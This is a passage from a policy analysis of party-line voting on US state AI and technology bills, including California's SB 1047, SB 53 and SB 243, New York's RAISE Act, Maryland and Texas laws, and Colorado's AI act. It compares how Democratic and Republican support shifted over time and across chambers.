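| Safety plan | Written protocol, open to the Attorney General | Framework published on the company's website |
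| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General | To the Office of Emergency Services |
| Enforcement | Attorney General can sue | Attorney General can seek civil penalties |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

SB 1047's ban on risky releases made the biggest difference to a company's legal exposure, because a developer with a complete safety plan could still break the law by releasing a dangerous model. SB 53 reduced that liability by mainly requiring developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan and report what goes wrong. The state can still fine companies that don't comply.

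SB 53's main duties apply to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to MultiState (2025), a government-relations firm. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as an incident that could injure 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage.

### The votes by party

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) page list members by name but don't give their parties. The totals below come from matching each member to a party. Party difference here counts all seated members, including those who did not vote.

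| Vote | Democrats | Republicans | Party difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Assembly, August 2024 | 46 yes, 7 no, 9 not voting | 2 yes, 9 no, 6 not voting | 62 points |
| SB 53, Senate, May 2025 (early version) | 27 yes, 0 no, 3 not voting | 10 yes, 0 no, 0 not voting | −10 points |
| SB 53, Assembly, September 2025 | 55 yes, 5 no or not voting | 4 yes, 16 no or not voting | 72 points |

In both Assembly votes, the difference between Democratic and Republican support was about twice the 35 points typical of a California bill. It grew from 62 to 72 points after Wiener dropped the heavier duties, as Democratic support rose from 74% to 92% and Republican support rose from 12% to 20%.

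### SB 1047 divided the Democrats

Seven Democrats voted against SB 1047, which was unusual. Eight other bills drew at least eight "no" votes in the same afternoon's session, and at most one Democrat voted against each of them. Republican opposition to SB 1047 was normal for the chamber.

One of those eight bills, AB 2655, also concerned AI. It required large online platforms to deal with deceptive election deepfakes, and it passed 59–8 with no Republican votes in favor, a party difference of 95 points. A third AI bill, on disclosure in political advertisements, passed 75–0. On the same day, one AI bill passed without opposition, another divided legislators by party, and SB 1047 split the majority party.

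Most of the members who didn't vote on SB 1047 seem to have abstained deliberately. Of the fifteen with no recorded vote, thirteen (seven Democrats and all six Republicans) have recorded votes on both the bill just before it and the one just after. The other two, Democrats Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, appear to have been absent throughout. Assembly members can add a vote later in the day if it doesn't change the result, so the thirteen could have recorded a position afterwards. Another member apparently did, because CalMatters first reported the count as 48–15 and the official total is 48–16.

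Those seven Democrats and the seven who voted "no" made up about a quarter of the Democrats present. The first seven withheld their support without openly defying the party.

Local industry doesn't explain which Democrats voted "no". If it did, opposition should have been concentrated around San Francisco and Silicon Valley, where the largest developers are based. Of the seven Democrats who voted "no", only Evan Low was from Silicon Valley. The other six came from Bakersfield, Sacramento, Ventura County, the San Fernando Valley and Orange County. Matt Haney and Phil Ting of San Francisco voted "yes", as did Marc Berman, whose district includes Mountain View, where Google is based.

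Some of the dissent looks more like the usual left–right division inside the party. Jasmeet Bains, whom party leaders had rebuked over the 2023 oil bill, was also the only Democrat to oppose a bill on tenancy and another on groundwater that afternoon. Cottie Petrie-Norris was the only Democrat to oppose a housing bill. But the other five did not vote against their party on any of those eight bills, so general conservatism can't explain the whole group. Trade associations had been lobbying against SB 1047 since the spring. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress all opposed it. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers.

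There is little sign of a populist alignment either. The two Republicans who voted yes were Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, the Assembly Republican leader until 2022. Bill Essayli, a prominent Trump supporter who later became a federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, did not vote.

### How opposition grew as the bill got weaker

SB 1047 met almost no recorded opposition at first. Senate committees approved it 9–0, 11–0 and 5–0, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) page. The 5–0 vote split by party, with five Democrats voting yes and both Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, withholding their votes, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) page.

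The full Senate then passed the bill 32–1 in May 2024, with seven members not voting, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) page. Democrats held 32 of the 40 seats, so a party-line vote in which nearly all Republicans did not vote would have produced the same result. The totals don't prove that this happened, but they aren't evidence of Republican support either.

By late August, 16 Assembly members opposed the bill, and the Senate's final vote was 30–9, even though the bill had become weaker in several ways over the summer. Wiener had dropped a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and developers no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The bill now barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk that it "will" cause harm, where an earlier draft had said "can". One change made the bill stricter by moving the start of annual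 audits from 2028 to 2026.

Concessions don't reliably reduce opposition while a bill is still moving through the legislature, because they coincide with the lobbying that prompts them. Legislators who paid little attention in April may have heard from several companies by August, so early committee votes are a poor forecast of the final vote on a frontier safety bill.

### SB 53 won back the Democrats

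The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May 2025, with all ten Republicans, including Jones and Seyarto, voting yes (California Legislature, 2025). At that point the bill contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, so the vote is weak evidence of support for broader safety requirements. An early committee analysis recorded no opposition.

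Wiener added the main duties on developers to SB 53 after a working group that Newsom had convened published its final report in June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), still lists "SENATE VOTE: 37-0" above its description of a much larger bill. The Senate cast that vote on the earlier version, so it isn't evidence of Republican support for safety frameworks.

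Republican support fell after Wiener added the new duties to the bill. On 1 July, before he added them, all three Republicans on the Assembly's judiciary committee voted "yes", according to Open States' *Vote on SB 53* (2025) page. Two weeks later, one of the four Republicans on the privacy committee voted "yes" on the expanded bill and three did not vote, Open States shows. Wiener then removed the expanded bill's requirement for annual outside audits starting in 2030, but when the privacy committee voted again on 11 September, still only one of its four Republicans voted "yes".

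The group split on that second vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) lists Diane Dixon as voting "yes", Alexandra Macedo as voting "no", and Carl DeMaio and Joe Patterson as not voting. Macedo had supported the early version in July. Patterson had voted against SB 1047 the year before, so not voting was a softer position.

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 to 7 on 12 September, with 14 members not voting. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8, with three not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) page. The totals don't show who the eight opponents were, but Republicans held ten Senate seats, so all eight could have been Republicans who had voted for the bill in May.

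Members who were in the Assembly for both bills provide a cleaner comparison, because elections had replaced many of their colleagues:

| Did not support SB 1047 | Still in the Assembly for SB 53 | Voted yes on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 Democrats | 9 | 7 |
| 15 Republicans | 12 | 2 |

Democrats Jacqui Irwin, Petrie-Norris and Avelino Valencia voted against SB 1047 but for SB 53. Dixon and Kate Sanchez were the only Republicans to do the same. The other two Republicans who supported SB 53, Jeff Gonzalez and Natasha Johnson, joined the Assembly after the SB 1047 vote, and both Republicans who had supported SB 1047 left before the SB 53 vote.

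Republicans became less hostile. In 2024, nine of 17 (53%) voted "no". SB 53 drew only seven "no" votes, so at most seven of 20 Republicans (35%) voted against it. At least nine others did not vote. Most Republicans who softened their position seem to have withheld their votes rather than supported the bill.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of liability, because several other things changed between the two votes. A California Legislature analysis called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". The bill also built on the recommendations of a group the governor had set up, so Democrats had less reason to expect another veto. The announcement from Governor Gavin Newsom's office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as a way to protect the public while helping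 the industry grow. A Democrat worried about looking hostile to business could vote for SB 53 much more easily than for SB 1047.

### Would the same votes pass a bill in a divided chamber?

All of this comes from a legislature where Democrats held at least three-quarters of the Assembly seats. SB 1047 needed 41 Assembly votes to pass and got 46 from Democrats alone. Republicans could support the bill, oppose it or skip the vote without affecting the result, and so could a few Democrats.

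One way to test how much this matters is to apply each party's rate of support to an Assembly with 40 Democrats and 40 Republicans:

SB 1047: (40 × 0.742) + (40 × 0.118) ≈ 34 votes

SB 53: (40 × 0.917) + (40 × 0.200) ≈ 45 votes

A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat chamber. At these rates of party support, SB 1047 would pass only if Democrats held at least about 51 seats, while SB 53 would need them to hold only about 35. SB 53, the lighter bill, could therefore pass under a narrow Republican majority, mostly because nearly all Democrats supported it.

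That margin is fragile. The first count on SB 53 was 45–7 and the final one was 59–7, so 14 "yes" votes appear to have come in late. Some of those members were probably out of the room. Others may have waited until the result was certain, which they couldn't do if their votes were needed to decide it. If support shrank by the same proportion, from 59 to 45, the estimated 45 votes in an evenly divided chamber would fall to about 34.

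Members would also behave differently if control of the chamber were at stake. Democratic leaders with no votes to spare would press harder on members like Bains, and Republican leaders would have a reason to get members who would otherwise not vote to vote no. A Republican speaker might never schedule the bill. The calculation is much more useful for comparing the two bills than for predicting whether either would pass in a state like Pennsylvania.

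New York's Republicans appear to have been more willing than California's to support a frontier safety bill. In June 2025 the state Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 to 1, and the Assembly passed it by 119 to 22. Democrats held 41 Senate seats and 103 Assembly seats, so at least 17 of the 22 Republican senators and at least 16 of the 47 Republicans in the Assembly must have voted yes. The share of members voting yes was therefore at most about 23 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans in the Senate, and at most about 66 points higher in the Assembly.

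Before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the RAISE Act, it required safety protocols and incident reports and, unlike SB 53, barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Republican senators in New York therefore voted for a version of the duty that made SB 1047 contentious in California.

New York's strict limits on abstention may partly explain the 58–1 vote, because a Republican with mild doubts could not skip it. The legislature also took up the bill in the last days of its session, when members get through many bills quickly. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Republicans will always oppose binding duties on frontier developers.

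### Republican-led states

Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. Like the California and New York bills, it came from a Democratic legislature, but individual Republicans have sponsored similar bills in other states. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia sponsored HB 286, which would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans. The White House opposed the bill, and it did not pass in the 2026 session. In Michigan, where Republicans control the House and Democrats control the Senate, Republican Sarah Lightner introduced HB 4668 in 2025 to require safety protocols from large developers.

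Few state AI bills have sponsors from both parties. Of the 260 measures Brookings counted in the first half of 2025, Democrats introduced 173, Republicans introduced 84, and three had sponsors from both parties. Democrats introduced most of the bills that placed strict duties on developers or businesses. Both of Wiener's bills also had only Democratic sponsors.

Texas's HB 149, which passed both chambers by wide margins in 2025, bans developing or using AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or deliberately discriminating against people. It applies to AI systems of any size and places no special duties on frontier developers. A company can comply without writing a safety framework or reporting an incident, provided it doesn't intend one of the banned uses. Republican votes for HB 149 are therefore weak evidence of how the same members would vote on a bill like SB 53.

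The Texas law fits a wider pattern. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) found in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* that Democratic-leaning states more often pursued transparency frameworks and risk reporting, while conservative states concentrated on specific harms such as child exploitation and election interference. Texas legislators introduced 19 bills on child safety and biometrics in 2025, more than in any other state, and passed five. Republican legislatures have so far preferred to punish kinds of harm that already occur, whereas a frontier safety bill regulates companies before anyone has been hurt.

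## State floor votes on privacy, children's online safety and platforms

Frontier safety bills have become law only where Democrats control the legislature, so they are poor evidence of how Republicans vote when they set the agenda. Laws on personal data, children's internet use and social media are better evidence, because Republican legislatures have passed many of them, some over strong objections from technology companies. Republicans voted almost unanimously for some of these laws and against others.

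The table compares votes on six of them. Party difference again counts all seated members, except for the two laws that passed unanimously, where it counts only members who voted. A negative figure means Republicans were more supportive.

| Law | Chamber | Democrats | Republicans | Party difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland data privacy, 2024 | House | 100 yes, 0 no, 2 not voting | 3 yes, 33 no, 3 not voting | 90 points |
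| Maryland data privacy, 2024 | Senate | 32 yes, 0 no, 2 not voting | 10 yes, 2 no, 1 not voting | 17 points |
| Utah data privacy, 2022 | Both | None against | None against | 0 |
| Texas platform moderation (HB 20), 2021 | Senate | 1 yes, 12 no | 17 yes, 1 no | −87 points |
| Florida sexual deepfakes (SB 1798), 2022 | Both | None against | None against | 0 |
| Texas app stores (SB 2420), 2025 | Senate | 10 yes, 1 no | 20 yes, 0 no | −9 points |
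| California companion chatbots (SB 243), 2025 | Assembly | 55 yes, 0 no, 5 not voting | 4 yes, 1 no, 15 not voting | 72 points |

The HB 20 figures come from LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2021) page and are for the Senate's 18–13 vote to take up the bill. Procedural votes can be misleading, but the Senate passed the bill itself by a similar split, 17–14, the same day.

### One privacy law, two Republican responses

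A comprehensive privacy law lets people see, correct and delete the data that companies hold about them, and limits what companies can do with it. Maryland's is stricter than most. It also limits how much data companies may collect, which is called data minimisation, according to *Maryland General Assembly Passes Maryland Online Data Privacy Act* (2024) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC had written a model bill for states the year before and testified in favour of Maryland's bill.

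A scorecard by EPIC and the consumer advocacy group PIRG gave the Maryland bill a B− (PIRG, 2024). That grade would make it the second-strongest state privacy law, after California's. Nearly half of the state laws received an F. These are advocates' grades, but they show how much laws with similar titles can differ.

The House vote followed party lines. The Maryland House of Delegates' roll call for the *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* (2024) shows 103 votes for and 33 against, and matching the names to parties shows that all 33 opponents were Republicans. Three weeks earlier, the House had voted 103 to 32 and 100 to 35 to reject two amendments to its own version of the bill from Jason Buckel, the Republican leader, according to the Maryland General Assembly's page for the *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* (2024).

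Senate Republicans, by contrast, voted 10–2 for the House's companion bill the day after the House vote, according to the roll call for the Senate of Maryland's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* (2024). The Senate then voted 42–0 to accept the House's changes to its own bill, as LegiScan's *MD SB541* (2024) page shows, so no senator voted against the text that 33 House Republicans had just opposed.

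Differences between constituencies can't easily explain why Republicans in Maryland's two chambers voted differently. Each district elects one senator and three delegates, so Republicans in both chambers represent many of the same voters and local businesses. If they had been voting with industry, the two groups should have voted similarly.

Lobbying doesn't explain it either, because the Senate passed its first version of the bill 46–0 despite opposition from several groups. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2024) lists the wireless trade group CTIA, the small-business federation NFIB, the Maryland Retailers Association and Maryland Right to Life as opponents before the Senate Finance Committee. The Maryland Chamber of Commerce wrote to the same committee asking for definitions that matched those of neighbouring states, according to PYMNTS's *Data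 Privacy Laws Threaten Small Businesses’ Digital Advertising Efforts* (2024).

The most likely explanation is party leadership. A House Republican leader proposed amendments that failed, and nearly all House Republicans then opposed the bill. This explanation is an inference from the order of events. If it is right, Republican support for a technology bill can fall from 77% to 8% without any change in the text. A frontier safety bill could be just as sensitive to the position a chamber's Republican leader takes.

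### The right to sue and bills written by companies

Businesses and privacy advocates have fought hardest over whether to include a private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company that breaks the law. Companies fear class actions over minor violations, while advocates doubt that an attorney general's office has enough staff to pursue most cases.

The dispute over a right to sue doesn't explain the split in Maryland's House, because Maryland's law creates no new right to sue and leaves enforcement to the state. California's chatbot law does let injured users sue, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025). The Civil Justice Association of California, a business-backed group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, opposed the bill, yet only one Assembly member voted "no".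 A right to sue may do more to stop bills in committee than to divide members on the floor.

Utah's 2022 privacy law leaves enforcement to the attorney general and passed without a dissenting vote. It closely resembles Virginia's 2021 law, which Reuters reported began as a draft from Amazon. Large companies benefit when many states copy a limited law, because they avoid having to comply with several stricter ones. Democrats in a Republican legislature can also accept such a law, because the alternative is usually no law. Utah's unanimous vote therefore isn't good evidence that its Republicans would support Maryland's version.

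Outside groups write model bills for legislators to introduce, including bills on AI. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) compared the wording of 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. One of the model bills the researchers looked for reportedly came from Workday, a human resources software company. Journalists had already found six state bills that resembled it, and the researchers found a seventh in Oklahoma, according to their summary, *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (2026).

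Civil rights groups also write model bills. One from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law became the basis of a proposed federal AI Civil Rights Act, and it shares substantial language with 11 other bills in Congress and in states such as Illinois and New York. Bills resembling Workday's became much rarer in 2025, while a handful resembling the Lawyers' Committee's appeared every year.

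This copying makes it risky to treat each state as separate evidence. If seven legislatures consider similar bills, they may all be responding to one company's draft. Support for that draft is also weak evidence of support for a bill the company opposes.

### Removing content and forbidding its removal

Texas's HB 20 reversed the parties' usual positions on regulating business. The 2021 law stops social media companies with more than 50 million monthly US users from banning Texans over their political views. It also requires them to set up a complaint system and report on the content they remove, according to The Texas Tribune's *Social media companies can’t ban Texans over political viewpoints* (2021).

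All 65 sponsors were Republicans, according to LegiScan. Bryan Hughes, the Senate sponsor, argued that platforms were common carriers, businesses such as telephone companies that must serve everyone. "Your cell phone provider doesn't cut you off because of your politics," Hughes told the Senate, according to KERA News (2021).

The House gave final approval by 78 to 42, with 27 members absent. Many Democrats had boycotted the session over an unrelated elections bill, so the 42 "no" votes probably understate the opposition.

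Democrats did not object in principle to regulating platforms. Democrats Donna Howard and Jon Rosenthal proposed amendments to let companies remove Holocaust denial and posts related to terrorism, and Republicans defeated them, according to Chamber of Progress' *Republicans defeated carve-out amendments, forcing Facebook, Twitter, and YouTube to publish hate*. The industry group opposed the bill, but the recorded votes support its account of how the parties split. Three amendments failed that evening by between 18 and 30 votes.

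The parties made opposite complaints about the same companies. In 2020 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress that Democrats often said the company removed too little and Republicans that it removed too much, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Senate approves bill to stop social media companies from banning Texans* (2021). California's AB 2655, which made large platforms act against election deepfakes, is nearly the opposite of Texas's HB 20. The party difference was 95 points on AB 2655 and −87 on HB 20.

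The parties were fighting over whose speech the platforms would carry, and they wanted incompatible rules. Counting both votes as hostility to "big tech" would therefore suggest a populist alignment that didn't exist. The left–right baseline also predicts poorly here, since Texas Republicans voted to put duties on private companies and Democrats voted against doing so.

The floor votes also make Republicans look more united than they had been. A similar bill from Hughes passed the Senate in 2019 but died in a committee of the Republican-controlled House. A new version got through the Senate in spring 2021, where a recorded vote went 18–13, but the House postponed it until it expired, according to LegiScan's *TX SB12* (2021) page. The third attempt succeeded in a special session whose agenda the governor controlled. Greg Abbott presented the law as a defence of conservative opinion in his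 office's signing announcement, *Governor Abbott Signs Law Protecting Texans From Wrongful Social Media Censorship*.

HB 20's reporting duties could still be relevant to frontier safety. They apply only to very large companies and require them to publish how they handle a risky part of their business, which is close to what California's SB 53 requires of AI developers. Texas Republicans clearly didn't consider that kind of rule unacceptable in itself, but they voted for it as part of a package whose main purpose they strongly supported, so the vote doesn't show that they would accept disclosure rules alone.

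### Sexual deepfakes

Laws against sexual deepfakes (realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people) avoid most of this conflict. Florida's SB 1798 made it a crime to share such images without the person's consent. Lauren Book, then the Senate's Democratic leader, sponsored the bill after criminals stole and traded private images of her. Both Republican-controlled chambers passed it unanimously.

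State bills on generative AI often address either election deepfakes or sexual deepfakes, which come from the same technology. A law on election deepfakes requires someone to decide which political content is deceptive, and each party may expect the other to abuse that power. Sexual deepfakes have an identifiable victim, and neither party gains from leaving them legal. Florida's law also punishes the person who shares the image and requires nothing of AI developers in advance. That approach fits Republican legislatures' preference for punishing specific harms, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for safety frameworks.

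### Age checks in Texas

Children's online safety bills have won broad majorities even when they put heavy duties on companies. Utah passed the first state law on age checks in app stores in 2025, and Texas passed the second, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas is Second State (After Utah) to Enact "App Store Accountability Act"*.

House Research Organization's *Requiring age verification and parental consent for app store purchases* (2025) describes how Texas's SB 2420 was meant to work. When someone in Texas opens an account, the app store checks whether they are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or an adult. It links each minor's account to a parent's and asks the parent to approve every download and purchase separately. Developers give each app an age rating and explain the rating. A store that applies widely used industry standards consistently and in good faith isn't liable for mistakes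 in checking ages or obtaining consent.

Eight of the nine sponsors of Texas SB 2420 were Republicans, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) page, but Democrats also supported the bill. Four of the five Democrats on the House committee voted for it, including James Talarico, and Terry Meza cast the committee's only vote against it. According to the encyclopedia article *Texas SB 2420 (2025)*, nine House members voted against the bill, and Sarah Eckhardt, an Austin Democrat, was the only senator to do so.

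The bill appealed to the two parties for different reasons. Conservatives could support it as a way to strengthen parents' authority. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised it for putting parents "back in the driver's seat". Democrats could treat it as consumer protection. The industry was also divided, because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, backed laws that made Apple and Google responsible for age checks.

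Civil-liberties groups object that age checks affect everyone. Adults have to prove their age to open an account, which makes anonymous internet use harder, and teenagers need permission to install even a news app. That objection got little support in the legislature. If the vote had split over civil liberties, some libertarian Republicans should have joined Eckhardt, but none of the 20 Republican senators did. The House committee's report listed no witnesses on either side. In October 2025, a technology trade association and a student group, Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, sued to stop the law.

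### Chatbots and frontier safety in the same chamber

California's SB 243 can be compared more directly with frontier safety legislation, because the Assembly voted on it two days before SB 53. The bill covers companion chatbots and followed reports that users, including a Florida teenager, had killed themselves after becoming attached to one. Operators have to keep a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. At least every three hours, they also have to remind users they know are minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

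The Assembly passed Senator Steve Padilla's bill 59–1. His office described the support as bipartisan, but only four of the 20 Republicans voted yes. Carl DeMaio voted no, and the other 15 did not vote. The share of Democrats voting yes was 72 points higher than the share of Republicans, about twice the usual gap in the chamber.

SB 53 received exactly the same number of votes from each party, 55 Democrats and four Republicans. In an evenly divided Assembly, the same rates of support would therefore give the chatbot bill no more votes than the frontier bill. Only two of the Republicans were the same people:

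| Republican | Chatbots (SB 243) | Frontier safety (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Dixon | Yes | Yes |
| Kate Sanchez | Yes | Yes |
| Laurie Davies | Yes | No or not voting |
| Joe Patterson | Yes | No or not voting |
| Jeff Gonzalez | Not voting | Yes |
| Natasha Johnson | Not voting | Yes |

Six of the 20 Republicans thus supported at least one of the bills, and the other 14 supported neither. Absences could explain a few of the differences, but there is no sign of a large group of Republicans who would regulate chatbots to protect children but not regulate frontier models. Two Democrats who had opposed SB 1047, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Avelino Valencia, did not vote on the chatbot bill and then voted for SB 53.

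Senate votes on the two bills differed more. In June 2025 Roger Niello was the only Republican to vote for the chatbot bill, and five voted against it. The Assembly then narrowed the bill, removed a requirement for outside audits and delayed its start. The Senate approved the amended version 33 to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) page. Democrats held 30 seats, so at least three Republicans must have voted for it. Eight senators voted against SB 53 that week.

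Republican support appears to have grown since. In January 2026 the Senate voted 38–0 for Padilla's SB 300, which would amend the chatbot law (LegiScan, *CA SB300*, 2026), so at least eight of the ten Republicans must have supported it. The vote suggests that the coalition on chatbots may last, but senators also passed an early version of SB 53 unanimously, before Wiener added its main duties.

In an unusual pairing, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the industry associations both opposed SB 243. The foundation argued that rules on what a chatbot may say about suicide regulate speech based on its content, and that the required safety procedure was too vague. It also objected to a ban on unpredictable rewards that keep users engaged, but the final bill doesn't include that ban. Few legislators seem to have been persuaded. The speech argument would probably have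 less force against a frontier bill, because requiring developers to publish a plan to prevent a biological attack doesn't control what a model says to an ordinary user.

### Shared sponsors and shared opponents

Some of the same people work on both online safety and frontier AI bills. Andrew Gounardes, the Brooklyn Democrat who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the Senate, earlier sponsored the SAFE for Kids Act, a 2024 law that restricts personalised social media feeds for minors. Wiener voted for the chatbot bill in two committees and on the Senate floor. Encode, a youth advocacy group, formally sponsored both of Wiener's frontier bills and has campaigned for laws against deepfakes.

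Their opponents overlap too. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed both SB 1047 and the chatbot bill, and Chamber of Progress opposed both SB 1047 and HB 20. Texas Republicans passed HB 20 despite the industry's objections, so those objections aren't enough to make Republicans vote no. They had their own reason to want that law, and a frontier safety bill would need to give Republicans one too.

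Children's safety is the most obvious issue to pair with frontier AI rules, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, has already tried this in Utah. He sponsored a 2025 law that lets people move their data between social media platforms. His frontier bill, HB 286, would also have made developers publish child-protection plans. It failed, although the same legislature had passed the country's first app-store law a year earlier. The White House opposed the bill, which made this a hard test, and adding child protection wasn't enough to overcome that opposition.

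## Vetoes, delays and repeals of state AI laws

The White House opposed Utah's frontier safety bill, and Democratic governors have similarly resisted AI bills from their own party. Jared Polis of Colorado, Gavin Newsom of California, Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Kathy Hochul of New York have each vetoed, delayed or weakened an AI bill that Democratic legislators wrote. These disputes show divisions inside the party that floor votes can hide. The majority behind Colorado's law did not last, as the legislature voted on it in 2024, 2025 and 2026 and a different coalition won each time.

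### Colorado passes a law its governor doubted

SB 24-205, Colorado's 2024 law on biased automated decisions, required both developers and deployers (the businesses and agencies that use the software) to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A deployer could meet that standard by running a risk-management programme, completing an impact assessment, reviewing each system every year and letting people appeal to a human. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, which was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

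The table shows votes on the law over three years. Party difference here counts only members who voted, because the records don't always identify absent members by party.

| Vote | A "yes" meant | Democrats | Republicans | Party difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 3 May 2024 | Pass the law | 18–4 | 5–7 | 40 points |
| House, 8 May 2024 | Pass the law | 39–6 | 2–16 | 76 points |
| Senate, 8 May 2024 (final) | Pass the law | 22–1 | 6–6 | 46 points |
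| House, August 2025 | Delay it | 30–12 | 18–2 | −19 points |
| Senate, August 2025 | Delay it | 3 against | None against | About −14 points |
| House, May 2026 | Replace it | 43–0 | 14–6 | 30 points |
| Senate, May 2026 | Replace it | 23–0 | 11–1 | 8 points |

The 2024 figures come from Colorado Capitol Watch's *House and Senate Votes for Bill* page, LegiScan and The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. As in Maryland, Republicans in the two chambers voted very differently on the same bill. Half of the Republican senators supported the final version, compared with two of the 18 Republicans who voted in the House.

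Some of the Democratic opposition probably came from the left. Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's main union federation, testified against the bill, according to a Colorado General Assembly (2024) hearing summary. Elisabeth Epps, one of the most left-wing House Democrats, voted against it in committee. The vote records don't include members' reasons, so it isn't clear from them which Democrats wanted stronger rules and which were worried about the effect on business.

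The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Colorado Governor Jared Polis to veto the state's AI bill. Polis signed it, but wrote to legislators that it might harm "an industry that is fueling critical technological advancements across our state" (The Colorado Sun, 2024). In the same letter, he asked Congress for a federal law that would "limit and preempt" state rules, according to the R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*. Soon afterwards, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main author, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised in a joint letter to revise the law, which gave companies little reason to prepare for the original version.

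### The 2025 delay divided Democrats

Legislators failed to agree on changes in the regular 2025 session. Polis then added AI to the agenda of an August special session that was mainly about a budget shortfall. Rodriguez introduced SB 4, a lighter set of disclosure rules, which passed two Senate committees, each by 4–3 (Colorado Capitol Watch, *House and Senate Votes for Bill*, 2025). The first vote split by party. In the second, Democrat Judy Amabile voted no with both Republicans.

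The deal collapsed over who would pay when an AI system discriminated. A late amendment made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, which generally lets an injured person recover the full damages from either. Technology companies warned that development would leave the state, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. Rodriguez then cut the bill down to a delay of Colorado's AI law until 30 June 2026.

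The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that almost all the votes against the delay came from Democrats. Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, withdrew as a sponsor of SB 4 and urged colleagues to vote no. "They don't want to be responsible," Titone said of the technology companies. Other Democrats, including Senator Jeff Bridges, defended the delay as time to reach a compromise.

The vote is a useful test of the populist alignment because the left wing of the Democratic Party was openly accusing large technology companies of bullying the legislature. Nearly all anti-establishment Republicans voted yes, on the opposite side from those Democrats. The yes votes listed by FastDemocracy (2025) include Scott Bottoms and Kenneth DeGraaf, two of the most conservative members of the House.

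Many groups besides large technology companies also asked for more time, including those representing school boards and school executives, which said schools couldn't afford to comply by February. Colorado's budget director estimated that the law would cost the state government alone $2.5 million to $5 million a year, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*. Democrats could therefore vote for the delay to protect school budgets without siding with software companies.

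### The 2026 replacement

Polis also set up a working group of businesses, unions and consumer groups, which met in private for months. In March 2026, every member approved a proposal that became the basis of SB 26-189, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026).

Colorado's replacement law dropped the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes. Deployers instead have to tell people when software will materially influence an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the software's role within 30 days and let that person correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Developers have to give deployers technical documentation. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, according to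 the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) page.

Each side wanted further changes. The AFL-CIO had opposed the 2024 bill but now objected to losing the bill's risk assessments, and it asked legislators to remove the 60-day grace period. The American Innovators Network, a small-developer group, wanted to make the grace period permanent. TechNet wanted deployers to disclose only the categories of data behind a decision. Jed Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, asked for a private right to sue. Rodriguez privately tried to bring back the impact assessments but gave up because start-ups and venture capitalists objected, according to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026).

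All 13 House Democrats who had not voted for the delay voted for the replacement, as a comparison with FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) list shows. Titone cosponsored the replacement. Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, voted for it because he thought some regulation was better than none, according to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026).

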